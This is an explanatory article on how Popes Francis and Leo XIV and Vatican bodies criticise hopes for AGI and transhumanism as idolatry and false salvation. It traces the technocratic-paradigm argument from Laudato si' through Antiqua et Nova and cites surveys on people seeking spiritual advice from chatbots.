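# Papal critiques of AGI and transhumanism as idolatry and false salvation

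## The documents, their authority and their terms

Since 2015 two popes and several Vatican offices have criticised the hope that technology will deliver people from suffering, limits and death. Francis, pope from 2013 until his death in April 2025, first made this criticism in a letter on the environment. His successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first major letter to artificial intelligence. Between these letters, Vatican writers addressed artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to perform any cognitive task a human can, and transhumanism, the view that humans can and should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. Their objections are mostly religious. They argue that putting an AI in God's place is idolatry, which in Catholic teaching means giving something created the honour or trust due to God alone, and that expecting machines to abolish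 death is faith in a false salvation.

AGI has other critics, many of them computer scientists, who fear that it could kill everyone. Like the enthusiasts, they believe AGI would be enormously powerful and change everything, so it isn't clear whether popes who call hopes for AGI false worship also dismiss the fear of it. The answer depends largely on which text one reads and whom its authors had in mind.

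### Seven texts, 2015 to 2026

- May 2015: Francis signs *Laudato si'*, an encyclical, which is a formal teaching letter from a pope. His subject is the environment, but he also attacks what he calls the "technocratic paradigm", the habit of letting efficiency, control and profit decide personal, social and economic questions.
- October 2023: Francis signs *Laudate Deum*, a shorter follow-up on climate change, in which he returns to that paradigm. It is an apostolic exhortation, a less solemn kind of papal letter.
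- December 2023: Francis releases his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, with AI as its theme.
- June 2024: Francis speaks about AI to the leaders of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, at their summit in southern Italy.
- January 2025: Two Vatican departments (the official word is "dicasteries"), one for doctrine and one for culture and education, publish the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a note of 117 paragraphs on how artificial and human intelligence compare.
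- February 2026: Leo XIV having approved it, a cardinal authorises publication of the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, a study of transhumanism and related ideas by a panel of theologians. The text goes online in March.
- May 2026: Leo XIV signs *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), the press bulletin for its release on 25 May, gives the date of signing as 15 May. That was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the letter in which Leo XIII responded to the industrial revolution.

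Popes seldom draft such texts alone, and they customarily don't name their helpers. A department under Cardinal Peter Turkson prepared a first draft of *Laudato si'*, but only Francis signed it. Leo's encyclical also has only one signature. The Vatican guarded the text closely, and according to the National Catholic Register's *Inside the Launch of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’*, even many bishops who expected an advance copy received only brief summaries, some of them cartoon-style infographics, and a list of suggested answers to likely press questions. Eleven years earlier, a journalist had posted a leaked copy of *Laudato si'* three days before its presentation.

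The two texts from Vatican bodies have more visible authorship. Four officials signed *Antiqua et Nova*: Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, who headed the two departments, and their secretaries, Armando Matteo and Paul Tighe. *Antiqua et Nova* does not list its drafters, but it refers readers who want the fuller theology to *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 book by an AI research group within the culture department. Some of the thinking probably came from there.

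The International Theological Commission names everyone who worked on its text. A sub-commission of nine, chaired by the priest Javier Prades López, prepared it. The commission discussed the subject between 2022 and 2025, and its members approved the final text unanimously. Fernández, who as head of the doctrine department is also the commission's president, took the text to Leo and then authorised its publication.

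### How strongly each text binds a Catholic

The pope and bishops exercise their teaching authority, which Catholics call the magisterium, at several levels. A papal speech carries less authority than an encyclical, though newspapers tend to report both as what "the Church says".

None of the seven texts contains an infallible definition, a rare kind of statement that Catholics must accept as beyond revision. Each is either ordinary teaching or something with less authority. *Lumen gentium* (1964), a document of the Second Vatican Council, asks Catholics to give a pope's ordinary teaching a "religious submission" of mind and will. In practice, this means a strong presumption that the pope is right and a real effort to understand him before disagreeing. According to *Lumen gentium*, the weight of a particular teaching depends on the kind of document, how often the pope repeats the point, and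 how he words it.

By that test the two encyclicals, *Laudato si'* and *Magnifica Humanitas*, stand highest. *Laudate Deum* comes a little below them.

The authority of *Antiqua et Nova* is harder to judge because the pope did not sign it as its author. Francis approved it at an audience on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication, and the four officials dated it 28 January. Under the doctrine department's 1990 instruction *Donum Veritatis*, documents the department issues with the pope's express approval share in his ordinary teaching, so the note is more than the opinion of two offices. But Francis gave it the usual kind of approval. The note lacks the formula *in forma specifica* ("in specific form"), which a pope uses to make a department's act fully his own.

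The same Latin phrase appears at the front of *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?*, but there it describes the vote of the International Theological Commission, not the pope's approval. The commission's members approved the exact wording and not just the main ideas. The commission advises the doctrine department, and its members write as theologians. Leo's consent to publication means that the text is sound enough to circulate under the commission's name, and a Catholic who finds its arguments weak may say so without dissenting from papal teaching. This advisory text contains some of the harshest language in the series, including its description of transhumanism as a presumption "both naive and arrogant".

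Unlike the commission's study, a message or a speech is the pope's own word, but he delivers it for an occasion and usually does not mean to settle anything. Its contents can gain authority when a later document quotes them. Francis said at the G7 summit that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, and the two departments then quoted the sentence in their doctrinal note *Antiqua et Nova*, in the paragraph on autonomous weapons.

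Leo has also acted outside these categories. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary that shares the encyclical's title, the Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro (2026) reports that the day after signing the encyclical, Leo set up an AI commission of seven Vatican institutions, which take turns coordinating it. This administrative step adds nothing to what Catholics must believe, and the commission is separate from the theologians' commission.

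A statement's authority depends on what kind of claim it makes as well as on the rank of the document. *Antiqua et Nova* calls it idolatry to substitute a human artifact for God. That principle binds Catholics because of the Ten Commandments, with or without the note. The note also observes that some people now turn to AI in search of meaning, which is a claim about society that sociologists could test. Its description of AGI as hypothetical is a technical judgement of January 2025 that no one has a religious duty to share. In *Donum Veritatis*, the doctrine department conceded that Church interventions which mix principles with passing circumstances have sometimes had shortcomings.

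Popes claim authority over faith and morals. How a future machine will behave is a question of fact, though what people ought to do about it is a moral question. A Catholic who believes that AGI is close, or that it is likely to be lethal, therefore does not contradict any Church teaching merely by believing it.

### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

AGI is an AI system able to perform any cognitive task a human can. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses human intellectual ability in every field. An AGI might do roughly as well as a competent person at tasks such as physics, persuasion and strategy, while a superintelligence would outdo the best people at all of them.

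*Antiqua et Nova* says in paragraph 9 that most AI systems do one kind of job, but that many researchers hope to build AGI, "a single system capable of operating across all cognitive domains". It adds that some people argue AGI could one day reach superintelligence, "surpassing human intellectual capacities", or contribute to "super-longevity" through biotechnology. Others fear that such developments, even if hypothetical, "could one day eclipse the human person", while still others welcome the change.

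The paragraph is short and fairly neutral. The criticism is in its footnote, where the departments identify the positions of transhumanists and posthumanists. Posthumanists hold that humanity has no fixed form worth preserving and may merge with or give way to machines. The departments fault both groups for treating the body as an obstacle. They don't criticize the people who are afraid, but they don't endorse the fear either, since they don't say whether it is reasonable. The word "eclipse" is vague and could mean either extinction or survival in a world where people no longer count for much.

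The meaning of "AGI" also changes within the documents. By paragraph 104 it is a form of AI that "would match or surpass human intelligence", a definition that includes part of superintelligence. It is therefore not always clear whether a given criticism concerns human-level systems or systems far beyond them.

The departments are definite that intelligence in a machine is functional, meaning that engineers judge it by whether the system produces the right responses, regardless of how. Human intelligence, they argue, belongs to the whole person, including body, emotions, relationships and moral sense. Even a future AGI that appeared truly intelligent would, in their view, "still remain functional in nature", and they deny that AI can think in the full human sense. They do not conclude from this that AGI is impossible. AGI is usually defined by the tasks a system can perform, so a machine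 could meet the definition without, on the Vatican's account, being able to think. This is a significant concession about danger, though perhaps an unintended one, because a system able to plan and carry out an attack on a power grid would do the same harm whether or not it had an inner life.

An existential risk is a danger that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, for example through a worldwide tyranny that no one could ever overthrow. Paragraph 101 of *Antiqua et Nova* uses the phrase in a slightly different sense, for technology that could threaten the survival "of entire regions or even of humanity itself". This includes regional disasters, which most specialists would leave out, and does not mention futures in which people survive but never recover. The note raises the subject while discussing autonomous weapons, in a part about war. Much of the worry among AI researchers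 is instead about a system that pursues the wrong goal very capably, whether or not anyone built it as a weapon.

### Three audiences

*Antiqua et Nova* is addressed to the people who hand on the faith, including parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, though the two departments behind it also hope to reach a wider public. It mostly discusses those who build AGI, long for it or dread it, rather than addressing them. These are at least three different groups, and a statement that applies to one can be wholly wrong about another.

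The departments write that some people "are tempted to turn to AI in search of meaning or fulfillment", and they connect this temptation with society's drift away from God. These people may have no opinion about superintelligence and no interest in radically extending their lives. A lonely man who treats a chatbot as his spiritual director is one example, and he can do so with the software already on his phone.

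Other people promise a technical paradise. The departments mention "some circles of scientists and futurists" who expect AGI to bring unimaginable advances. The International Theological Commission describes transhumanists as people who look to technology for individual immortality. Such people need not pray to anything, and most would say they are making a forecast about medicine and engineering that is either right or wrong.

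People who warn of catastrophe also make a forecast, though a much darker one. *Antiqua et Nova* mentions them in paragraph 9, as the "others" who fear, and in paragraph 101, as "AI researchers". The accusation of idolatry comes in paragraph 105, in a separate section titled "AI and Our Relationship with God". It directly follows the sentence about people who seek meaning, and the optimists about AGI appear only a few lines earlier. In this passage, the departments aim the charge most clearly at the seekers and less clearly at the optimists, and they do not mention the researchers who warn of catastrophe.

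However, position on the page can't settle the matter. Someone who dreads a superintelligence credits a machine with more than human power, and a critic could call that a kind of reverence. The groups also overlap. An engineer may believe that a badly made superintelligence would kill everyone and that a well-made one would end disease, and may give the hope of ending disease as her reason for taking the risk. Criticism of that hope bears on whether she has a good enough reason to keep building, but it doesn't show that her fear is mistaken.

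## How Laudato si' criticises faith in technical progress

In *Laudato si'* (2015), Francis spends one chapter on environmental damage and another on the biblical account of creation, then asks what has gone wrong with people. His answer, in paragraphs 101 to 114, is mostly about technology. It contains so little theology that someone who doesn't believe in God could accept nearly all of it, which may be why he and Leo could later apply it to AI with so few changes.

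### From power to a way of seeing

Francis begins by giving thanks for two centuries of inventions, from steam engines to nanotechnologies. He credits technology with having "remedied countless evils" and finds beauty in aircraft and skyscrapers. He then points out that these abilities give power only to those with the knowledge and, above all, the money to use them. His examples of this power include nuclear bombs and the technology with which totalitarian states killed millions. He thinks people's sense of responsibility has grown much more slowly than their power, and that they overlook this because they count every gain in power as progress.

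In paragraph 106, Francis says that the basic problem lies deeper, in the way modern people face the world as a subject taking control of an object. People have always altered nature, but for a long time they worked with what things offered them. (A sailing boat would be an example, though Francis doesn't give one.) Now they treat the world as formless material and extract whatever they can. He calls the experimental method "already a technique of possession, mastery and transformation".

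Francis then argues more broadly that people take the method and aims of science as the pattern for understanding everything, including one another, and disregard whatever they cannot measure or control. He says businesses adopt each new technology for profit without asking whom it might hurt.

Francis therefore criticises both who holds the power and how everybody has learned to think. Fixing the first problem may leave the second unchanged. If governments took the world's AI systems from private companies and shared them out fairly, the new owners could still judge everything by efficiency. Francis recognises this in paragraph 195, where he finds the same instrumental reasoning in free markets and central planning.

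The last step in the argument is that once people are used to controlling things, they see any limit as a fault that hasn't been fixed yet. In 2015 Francis applies this mainly to natural resources. He says the idea of unlimited growth, which appeals to economists, financiers and technologists, depends on the lie that the earth's goods are infinite. He leaves the application to human limits mostly implicit, but Leo spells this out eleven years later in *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he complains that people now see illness, old age and vulnerability primarily as defects to correct.

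Hanby (2015) argues in *The Gospel of Creation and the Technocratic Paradigm* that a habit of control leads to a war on limits because of how experimental science works. If scientists know nature by manipulating it, then truth comes to mean whatever is technically possible, and they can find out what is possible only by breaking through the present limits. Hanby concludes that the drive to control belongs to the structure of experimental reasoning and doesn't depend on greed or any other motive. Francis Bacon, the seventeenth-century English champion of experimental science, for example, promoted the new method in the name of charity. Hanby's account makes the paradigm a more interesting idea than a complaint about greedy companies, but it also makes it much harder to see how anyone could escape the paradigm.

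Francis wavers on whether people can use technology as a mere instrument. In paragraph 108 he says that doing so is nowadays "inconceivable", but in paragraph 112 he says that people do sometimes free themselves from the technocratic paradigm, for example when small producers form cooperatives and adopt cleaner methods, or when engineers set out to relieve actual suffering. Perhaps he means that groups within a culture can free themselves even if the whole culture can't.

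### The debt to Guardini

Many of the darkest sentences in these paragraphs come from Romano Guardini (1885–1968), a German priest and philosopher. The encyclical cites his 1950 book *The End of the Modern World* in eight footnotes. Francis takes from it the line that "contemporary man has not been trained to use power well" and the claim that technology ultimately advances for the sake of power, not profit or human welfare. According to the Catholic Education Resource Center's summary of the book, Guardini also thought that people's belief in their own good intentions hid from them how destructive their technology could be, a point that is relevant to AI.

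Francis had known this work for decades. In 1986, as the Argentine Jesuit Jorge Mario Bergoglio, he began a doctorate on Guardini in Germany, which he never finished (Word on Fire, *Laudato Si and Romano Guardini*, 2015). He had meant to write about the idea of opposition in Guardini's thought (de Gaal, 2019). His predecessor, Benedict XVI, also admired Guardini. But *Philosophical and Theological Contributions by Romano Guardini and Jacques Ellul* (Singbo, 2020) compares a document from each pope and finds that one stresses the ambivalence of technology, while the other is about the logic of the technocratic paradigm. The second description plainly fits *Laudato si'*.

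Guardini was less gloomy than the quotations suggest. In one of his letters from Lake Como, written in the 1920s and published in English as Guardini (1994), *Man and Technique*, he accepts that the old European culture is dying and sees no use in trying to preserve it. He argues that people must say yes to the technical age. "What we need is not less technology but more", he writes, then corrects himself to say it should be stronger, more considered and more human. He also credits Christianity with making modern technology possible, since only people who felt sure of eternal life would have had the confidence to develop it.

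Guardini worried that the forces people had released were no longer under anyone's control. He thought that humanity, having once shaped the chaos of nature into a world to live in, now faced a second chaos of its own making. Only a new kind of person, with more inner freedom and a stronger sense of responsibility, could master it. He leaves open how a society would produce such people or know that it had succeeded. Francis faces the same problem when he calls for a "bold cultural revolution".

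### The myth of progress and the technical remedy

In paragraph 60 of *Laudato si'*, Francis uses "myth of progress" to mean the belief that new technology will solve ecological problems by itself, without ethical thought or deep change. The term doesn't cover people who merely expect technology to help a great deal. Francis also rejects the opposite extreme, that human beings are only a threat to the planet and there should be fewer of them, and he looks for workable futures between the two. In 2015 he seems to have thought the myth was already fading, since he remarks in paragraph 113 that people no longer trust blindly in a better tomorrow built on technical skill.

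In paragraph 111, Francis also argues that environmental problems are connected, so anyone who seeks "only a technical remedy" for each one separates what belongs together and hides the deeper cause. His earlier example of air conditioning may illustrate this. Air conditioners relieve the heat, the companies that sell them encourage demand, and people use more and stronger machines, although burning fuel to run them adds to the heat outdoors. A more efficient air conditioner would help, but it wouldn't change the habit. Francis does not object to the machine itself. He criticises seeking only technical remedies, so the passage does not support an argument against all technical work on AI safety.

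Francis gives the religious reason for this criticism earlier, in paragraph 75, where he says that people who forget God as all-powerful Creator end up "worshipping earthly powers", or else put themselves in God's place and claim an unlimited right over creation. Unless the world belongs to someone else who can set terms for its use, only our own wishes restrain us. The Vatican's later charge of idolatry against some uses of AI has roots in this argument.

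This is doubtful as a claim about how people behave. Plenty of atheists respect nature's limits, and Francis admits in paragraph 116 that Christians themselves have handed on a "Promethean vision of mastery over the world", so belief in a Creator evidently didn't prevent it. (Prometheus, in Greek myth, stole fire from the gods.) The argument works better as an explanation of why a Catholic should accept limits. Someone who rejects it can still share Francis's worries about power and profit but will need a different reason to respect any limit.

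### How the argument reached AI

In the chapter on technology, Francis mentions robotics and the digital revolution but not AI. He adds AI eight years later in *Laudate Deum* (Francis, 2023), where he says that recent years have confirmed his diagnosis. He writes that AI and other new technologies "start with the notion of a human being with no limits", whose abilities technology can expand for ever, and that the technocratic paradigm "monstrously feeds upon itself". He grants that lithium and silicon are finite, but he thinks the obsession with increasing human power is a worse problem than any shortage. He also asks again whose hands this power will end up in.

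Francis's claim about limitless human beings is too sweeping. It describes some transhumanists well, but not a team that trains a model to forecast floods, and he gives no evidence that most AI researchers start from any particular idea of the human being. Many researchers with grand hopes expect the machine's abilities to grow without limit, rather than their own.

Two months later, Francis extended the argument from natural resources to human mortality in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (2023), his message for the World Day of Peace. In a section on the "sense of limit", he writes that algorithms produce statistical estimates, and that some part of reality will escape measurement however much computing power people have. Human beings are also mortal "by definition", he writes, and those who try to overcome every limit through technology, out of an obsessive wish to control everything,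 risk losing control of themselves. He fears that a quest for absolute freedom could end in a "technological dictatorship".

These two kinds of limit need separate arguments. Most engineers would readily agree that a model can't predict everything, which is close to a mathematical point. But the claim that people ought to accept death is moral and religious, and the definition of "human" can't settle it. Francis's reason is that people receive fulfilment as a gift, and that someone who insists on being self-sufficient can't accept gifts.

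Francis gave the most practical version of this criticism to the G7 leaders in June 2024. He read only part of his text aloud because speakers had a time limit, but the full text went into the official record, according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB) report *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*. The full text, *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), describes software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve a sentence at home. The software predicts whether the prisoner will offend again from data such as ethnic origin, education and credit rating, and an old unpaid parking fine may affect the result. People change and surprise those who thought they knew them, but the software takes account only of what somebody could enter as data, which is a concrete example of the abstract complaint in paragraph 107.

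Francis warned the leaders that AI could strengthen the technocratic paradigm, and he urged them to make it "a bulwark against its expansion" instead. It isn't obvious how AI could do this, though he clearly expects it to depend mostly on politics. He also leaves a tension unresolved. He first describes AI as above all a tool, whose good or harm depends on its use, but later argues that no innovation is neutral, because every technology arranges power among people and carries its inventors' view of the world. Some of his technical description has dated badly, especially the claim that generative AI only repeats ideas it finds. Leo is more careful and warns that any statement about AI may soon be out of date.

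In paragraphs 92 to 96 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo restates Francis's definition of the technocratic paradigm and repeats Guardini's line about power. On whether technology is neutral, he says it is "not simply a tool", since it can become the standard by which people judge everything. He adds that large companies, rather than states, now often control the platforms, data and computing power, and so decide who can take part and on what terms. He asks readers to judge these systems by whether they protect the vulnerable, give fair access and leave people able to participate.

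His main addition comes in paragraphs 112 and 113. He says the paradigm tempts people to see themselves as projects to optimise. He also thinks a single human faculty can spread until it ruins the balance, as one species can in an ecosystem. When people make intelligence absolute, it overshadows affection, the will, commitment and relationships. He adds that he has nothing against intelligence itself.

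Leo doesn't mention AGI in that paragraph, but it is more relevant to hopes for AGI than Francis's remarks about limitless human beings are. People who expect a superintelligence to solve the world's problems usually assume that the world lacks the intelligence to solve them. That is plausible for some problems. If doctors understood Alzheimer's disease better, they could probably treat it. It is much less plausible for hunger, since the world already grows enough food.

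### An example: AGI, the climate and the poor

Suppose someone argues that the best climate policy is to build AGI as fast as possible, because it will solve climate change by designing cheap fusion reactors, better batteries and machines that pull carbon out of the air.

Much of this does not conflict with the popes' criticism. Whether an AGI could design a working reactor is a technical question, and in *Laudato si'* Francis says that the Church does not presume to settle scientific questions. In *Laudate Deum* he calls some methods of capturing emissions promising. If an AGI produced a good reactor design, the popes' argument would not require a Catholic to refuse it.

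One objection to the claim that AGI will solve climate change is that relying on it would give power to whoever owned the AGI and the patents. The poorest countries, which have contributed least to the warming, would have to buy from them. The claim also reduces climate change to an amount of carbon to remove, which leaves out who emitted it and what they owe to those who suffer from it. Francis notes that emissions per person in the United States are about seven times the average of the poorest countries. Finally, the claim makes restraint look pointless. In 2015 Francis proposed that some parts of the world accept lower growth so that others could have more, but a person waiting for fusion would hear that as giving up.

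Francis is harshest about trusting in inventions that don't exist yet. He writes that to suppose new technical interventions will solve all future problems is "a form of homicidal pragmatism, like pushing a snowball down a hill". Emissions continue while people wait, some of the damage is irreversible, and if the invention comes late or never, the poor suffer most. Leo points out that current AI systems use enormous amounts of energy and water, so waiting for AI to provide the solution does further environmental damage.

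This argument seems right as a case against delay, but weaker as a case that the cure must involve a change of heart. Francis himself cites the ozone layer as a success. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals destroying it, manufacturers found substitutes, and most people went on using refrigerators as before. That took political will, as he says, but hardly a new spirituality, and the same might be true of cheap fusion.

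The critique is stronger on poverty. An AGI that doubled the world's output wouldn't necessarily give anything to a family with nothing to sell. Francis objects to those who argue that market growth alone will end hunger and poverty. His objection would also apply if machines produced the growth, because someone would still have to decide who gets the proceeds.

### Technology's record, and whether anyone could test the paradigm

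An admirer of technology can reply to these criticisms by pointing to its results. Vaccination wiped out smallpox. The share of people living in extreme poverty fell from more than a third in 1990 to about a tenth by 2015, and much of that fall came from economic growth in countries that were adopting new technology. If the technocratic paradigm produced these gains, the admirer can argue, more of it would help the poor.

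The admirer can also object that the paradigm explains too much. Francis finds it, or its effects, in high finance, drab apartment blocks, talk of sustainable growth and the experimental method. He says that even the best ecological projects can get caught up in it. If the paradigm is blamed whenever technology does harm, and any good is credited to someone directing it well, it is hard to think of a result that would count against the theory. Hanby's version is the most open to this objection, because on his reading even good intentions are not evidence that someone has escaped the paradigm.

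The record of vaccines and growth refutes an outright rejection of technology, but neither pope holds that view. Francis says he isn't against innovations that improve people's lives, and that nobody is suggesting a return to the Stone Age. In his peace message he gives thanks that science has remedied "countless ills". Leo calls technological progress "valuable in itself" and tells developers that their work can be a way of taking part in God's creation. The smallpox case even supports the popes' view, since the vaccine had existed for well over a century before governments, including Cold War rivals, worked together to get it to people who could never have paid for it.

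Modern vaccines came out of the experimental method, which Francis describes in paragraph 106 as a technique of possession. He can't easily praise such results while treating the method as the source of the harm he criticises. Paragraph 107 gives him a better position, that the method does good within its own field but does harm when people apply it to everything.

No experiment could show that a whole civilisation thinks in the wrong way, but smaller claims in the argument are easier to check. Researchers can find out who owns the computing power, whether a court's software treats prisoners unfairly, and whether poor people share in the gains from a new machine. Francis lists questions to ask of any proposed project, including what it will accomplish, for whom, and who will pay the costs. In paragraph 194, he judges progress by whether development leaves behind a better world and a higher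 quality of life. The end of smallpox meets that standard, and so would a cure for Alzheimer's disease found by an AGI, provided that patients could get it.

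## Why Antiqua et Nova calls AI worship idolatry

In *Laudato si'*, Francis warned that people who forget the Creator end up worshipping earthly powers. Ten years later *Antiqua et Nova*, a document from two of his Vatican departments, applied the warning to AI in paragraphs 104 to 107. These paragraphs cover behaviour ranging from letting computers manage resources to bowing down before one, but they don't call all of it idolatry.

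### Control, optimism and longing

Antiqua et Nova first says that technology gives people remarkable tools for managing the world's resources, but "in some cases, humanity is increasingly ceding control of these resources to machines". It gives no example. One might be a power company that lets software balance its grid, which nobody would call idolatry. Presumably the departments make this point first because they see handing over control as a habit that can grow into something worse.

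The departments next mention the AGI optimists, without saying here that they are wrong. Paragraph 104 ends with the people who seek meaning or fulfilment in AI. The departments write that only communion with God can truly satisfy these longings, and they cite the opening of Augustine's *Confessions*, where he tells God that the human heart is restless until it rests in him. Augustine didn't think this restlessness was a fault. On his view, a person who wants a great deal from a chatbot wants something real but is looking for it in the wrong place. No survey could confirm or refute the departments' claim, because if someone reported that an AI had given her life a purpose, they could answer that she wasn't *truly* satisfied.

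### An idol that answers

Paragraph 105 opens with the charge: "the presumption of substituting God for an artifact of human making is idolatry". (The intended meaning is putting an artifact in God's place.) Antiqua et Nova supports this with three passages from Exodus. One forbids carved images, another forbids gods of cast metal, and the third tells the story of the golden calf. Moses has been up Mount Sinai for weeks, and the Israelites, who don't know what has become of him, ask his brother Aaron to make gods to lead them. Aaron makes a calf from their gold earrings and announces a feast for the next day.

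The story fits AI better than the departments' brief citation suggests. The Israelites wanted guidance because Moses, who usually told them what God wanted, was away. Aaron announced the feast in honour of the God of Israel, so some of the people may have thought they were still worshipping God, only with a visible aid. A Christian who gradually lets a chatbot take over his prayers could make the same mistake.

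*Antiqua et Nova* then cites Psalm 115, in which the poet mocks the statues of other nations because they have mouths but do not speak. The document says AI may be more seductive than these old idols because it can speak, "or at least gives the illusion of doing so".

After its remark about speech, Antiqua et Nova cites Revelation 13:15. In that chapter, a beast rules the earth, and a second beast gives breath to an image of the first, so that the image can speak and have everyone who refuses to worship it killed. Many scholars take the first beast to be the Roman Empire, with its cult of the emperors. The verse is an odd choice to illustrate seductiveness, since the image gets its worshippers by threatening them. Two verses later, nobody can buy or sell without the beast's mark. The image belongs to a political and economic power, which is closer to what Leo XIV worries about than to anything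 in paragraph 105.

Some evidence that a voice makes a difference comes from Hinduism, which has no general ban on images. Participants in *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) were more concerned when AI simulated the presence, voice or authority of religious figures than when it only depicted them. One described a video in which a realistic Krishna gives teenagers advice about love that supposedly comes from the Gita but isn't really in it. Even laughing at the video was uncomfortable, the participant said, because "it feels like you are laughing at the deity" as well as at whoever made it. This is one person's reaction, but it matches the departments' concern that a talking image is harder to dismiss than a silent one, even for someone who knows the words are wrong.

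### How worship of AI becomes worship of humanity

*Antiqua et Nova* next argues that AI is "but a pale reflection of humanity". People design it, train it on human writing and pictures, and keep it running. The note adds that AI lacks many human capacities and makes mistakes. The word "pale" fits poorly with paragraph 3, which says that AI can produce new work with a speed and skill that often rival or surpass human abilities.

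The argument would apply even to a very capable machine. In paragraph 106, Antiqua et Nova quotes the Book of Wisdom, a Jewish text written in Greek around the time of Christ's birth, which Catholics count as Scripture and Protestants generally don't. It says of the idol-maker that "he is better than the objects he worships since he has life". The comparison is about life, not ability. By this standard, a system that beat every human at every intellectual task would still be lifeless, and so lower than the person who worshipped it. Someone who thinks a future AI could be conscious will dispute this, and quoting the verse won't settle the matter.

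A few verses earlier, in lines that Antiqua et Nova doesn't quote, the same author describes a potter who makes idols because he thinks one must profit however one can. The potter knows better than anyone that his gods are clay, so a person can make an idol without believing in it.

Antiqua et Nova ends paragraph 105 by claiming that "it is not AI that is ultimately deified and worshipped, but humanity itself". If everything in a model came from people, whoever reveres it is indirectly revering human knowledge and power. Humanity then becomes "enslaved to its own work". The footnote explains this by citing a 1987 encyclical in which John Paul II wrote that the benefits of science and technology, "including the computer sciences", do not free people from every form of slavery. He thought that without moral guidance, such resources easily turn against people and oppress them. People can become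 enslaved in this way just by depending on what they have made until they can no longer question it.

This argument is clever but uncomfortable for the Church to use. In 1841 the German philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach argued that God is a projection of humanity's own best qualities, which people then worship as something above them. The departments say much the same about AI. They can answer that AI is a human product and God isn't, but Feuerbach would have denied that God is any different. The claim that AI worship is worship of humanity also seems too broad, since a mathematician astonished by a machine's proof that no human had thought of isn't obviously admiring humanity.

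Paragraph 107 of *Antiqua et Nova* describes the relationship with God that the Vatican thinks AI is displacing, in which God meets people in the heart and treats each one "as a 'Thou,' always and forever". A chatbot also addresses its user as "you", but on the Vatican's account of machine intelligence, there is no one in the machine who could mean it.

### Which acts the charge covers

The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic belief, defines idolatry as "divinizing what is not God" (paragraph 2113). This includes pagan worship, but also treating things such as power, pleasure, race, the state or money as divine. Paragraph 2114 describes an idolater as someone who transfers his sense of God to anything else. Paragraph 2112 quotes Psalm 115, including the verse that says people who make idols become like them, as do "all who trust in them".

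With a definition this wide, the charge in *Antiqua et Nova* could cover at least four acts:

- Worshipping an AI literally, for example by praying to it. The Vatican departments name this when they write of something "deified and worshipped".
- Looking to an AI for the ultimate meaning of one's life. The departments name this too.
- Handing moral judgement over to an AI. They come close to naming this when they warn against treating AI as a greater "Other" with which to share "existence and responsibilities". In paragraph 111 they quote the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine", but unworthy is a milder word than idolatrous.
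- Expecting an AI to rescue humanity. Nowhere in these paragraphs do the departments call this hope idolatry. The complaint about technical salvation is a separate argument, which Vatican writers direct mainly at transhumanists.

Antiqua et Nova qualifies even its claim about the second act, saying only that people who turn to AI as a greater Other *risk* creating a substitute for God. Someone who asks a chatbot one night what life is for has at most given in to a temptation, and hasn't yet put AI in God's place.

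### People who call AI a god

The best-known literal case of AI worship is Way of the Future, a church started in 2015 by Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google. Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* recounts that he filed to register it with the American tax authorities, for the worship of a "Godhead" based on AI, and that in 2017 he said engineers were creating something that "will effectively be a god". The church later closed. When he revived it in 2023, he spoke of machines that could see and know everything and might guide people "in a way that normally you would call God", according to CathNews' *Former Google engineer's AI church* (2023).

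Levandowski's words match paragraph 105 almost exactly, since he describes a human artifact, gives it the attributes of God and hopes for its guidance. But he also said he wanted to help people understand AI and have more say in its use, which sounds more like the aim of a civic association than of a cult. The revived church had drawn "a couple thousand" people, according to a news site cited in Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023). Even if the number is right, many of those people may only have been curious.

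Other people in the industry have used similar language with less commitment. In November 2023 Elon Musk joked that "digital god" would arrive before the courts decided the copyright lawsuits against AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI described his company's product that month as "magic intelligence in the sky". These remarks show that both men readily use religious language about AI, but they are poor evidence of worship. Musk has also spent years warning that AI is dangerous.

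The general public rarely compares AI to a god. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected people's metaphors for AI, and 141 responses, or 1%, likened it to a god, usually because it seems to know everything. By comparison, 57 likened it to a thief and 210 to an animal, such as a dog learning tricks.

### Asking a chatbot about God

Seeking spiritual advice from AI is much more common than worshipping it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February that about half of American adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, so even an unusual use involves many people.

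The highest figures come from Barna, an American firm that surveys religious life, working with Gloo, a company that sells technology to churches. Barna surveyed 1,514 adults online in November 2025, with quotas to match the population, and 442 Protestant pastors a month later. In Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), 30% of the adults agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's, as did 34% of practising Christians and 44% of Millennials. Agreement doesn't necessarily show trust in AI, since a person who distrusts both pastors and chatbots could also agree. In the result closest to the Vatican's worry, 54% of practising Christians would "completely or somewhat" trust AI's advice on having a sense of meaning or purpose, compared with 6% of the pastors.

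However, 65% of practising Christians were also concerned about AI replacing God. Some people must have given both answers, and it is hard to call them idolaters when they share the Vatican's fear. Their use of AI is also fairly ordinary. Asking what a verse in Romans means is more like consulting a commentary than an oracle. Barna reports that about a third had asked AI for spiritual guidance or about the Bible in the past month, and that these uses ranked near the bottom of the list, well below looking things up.

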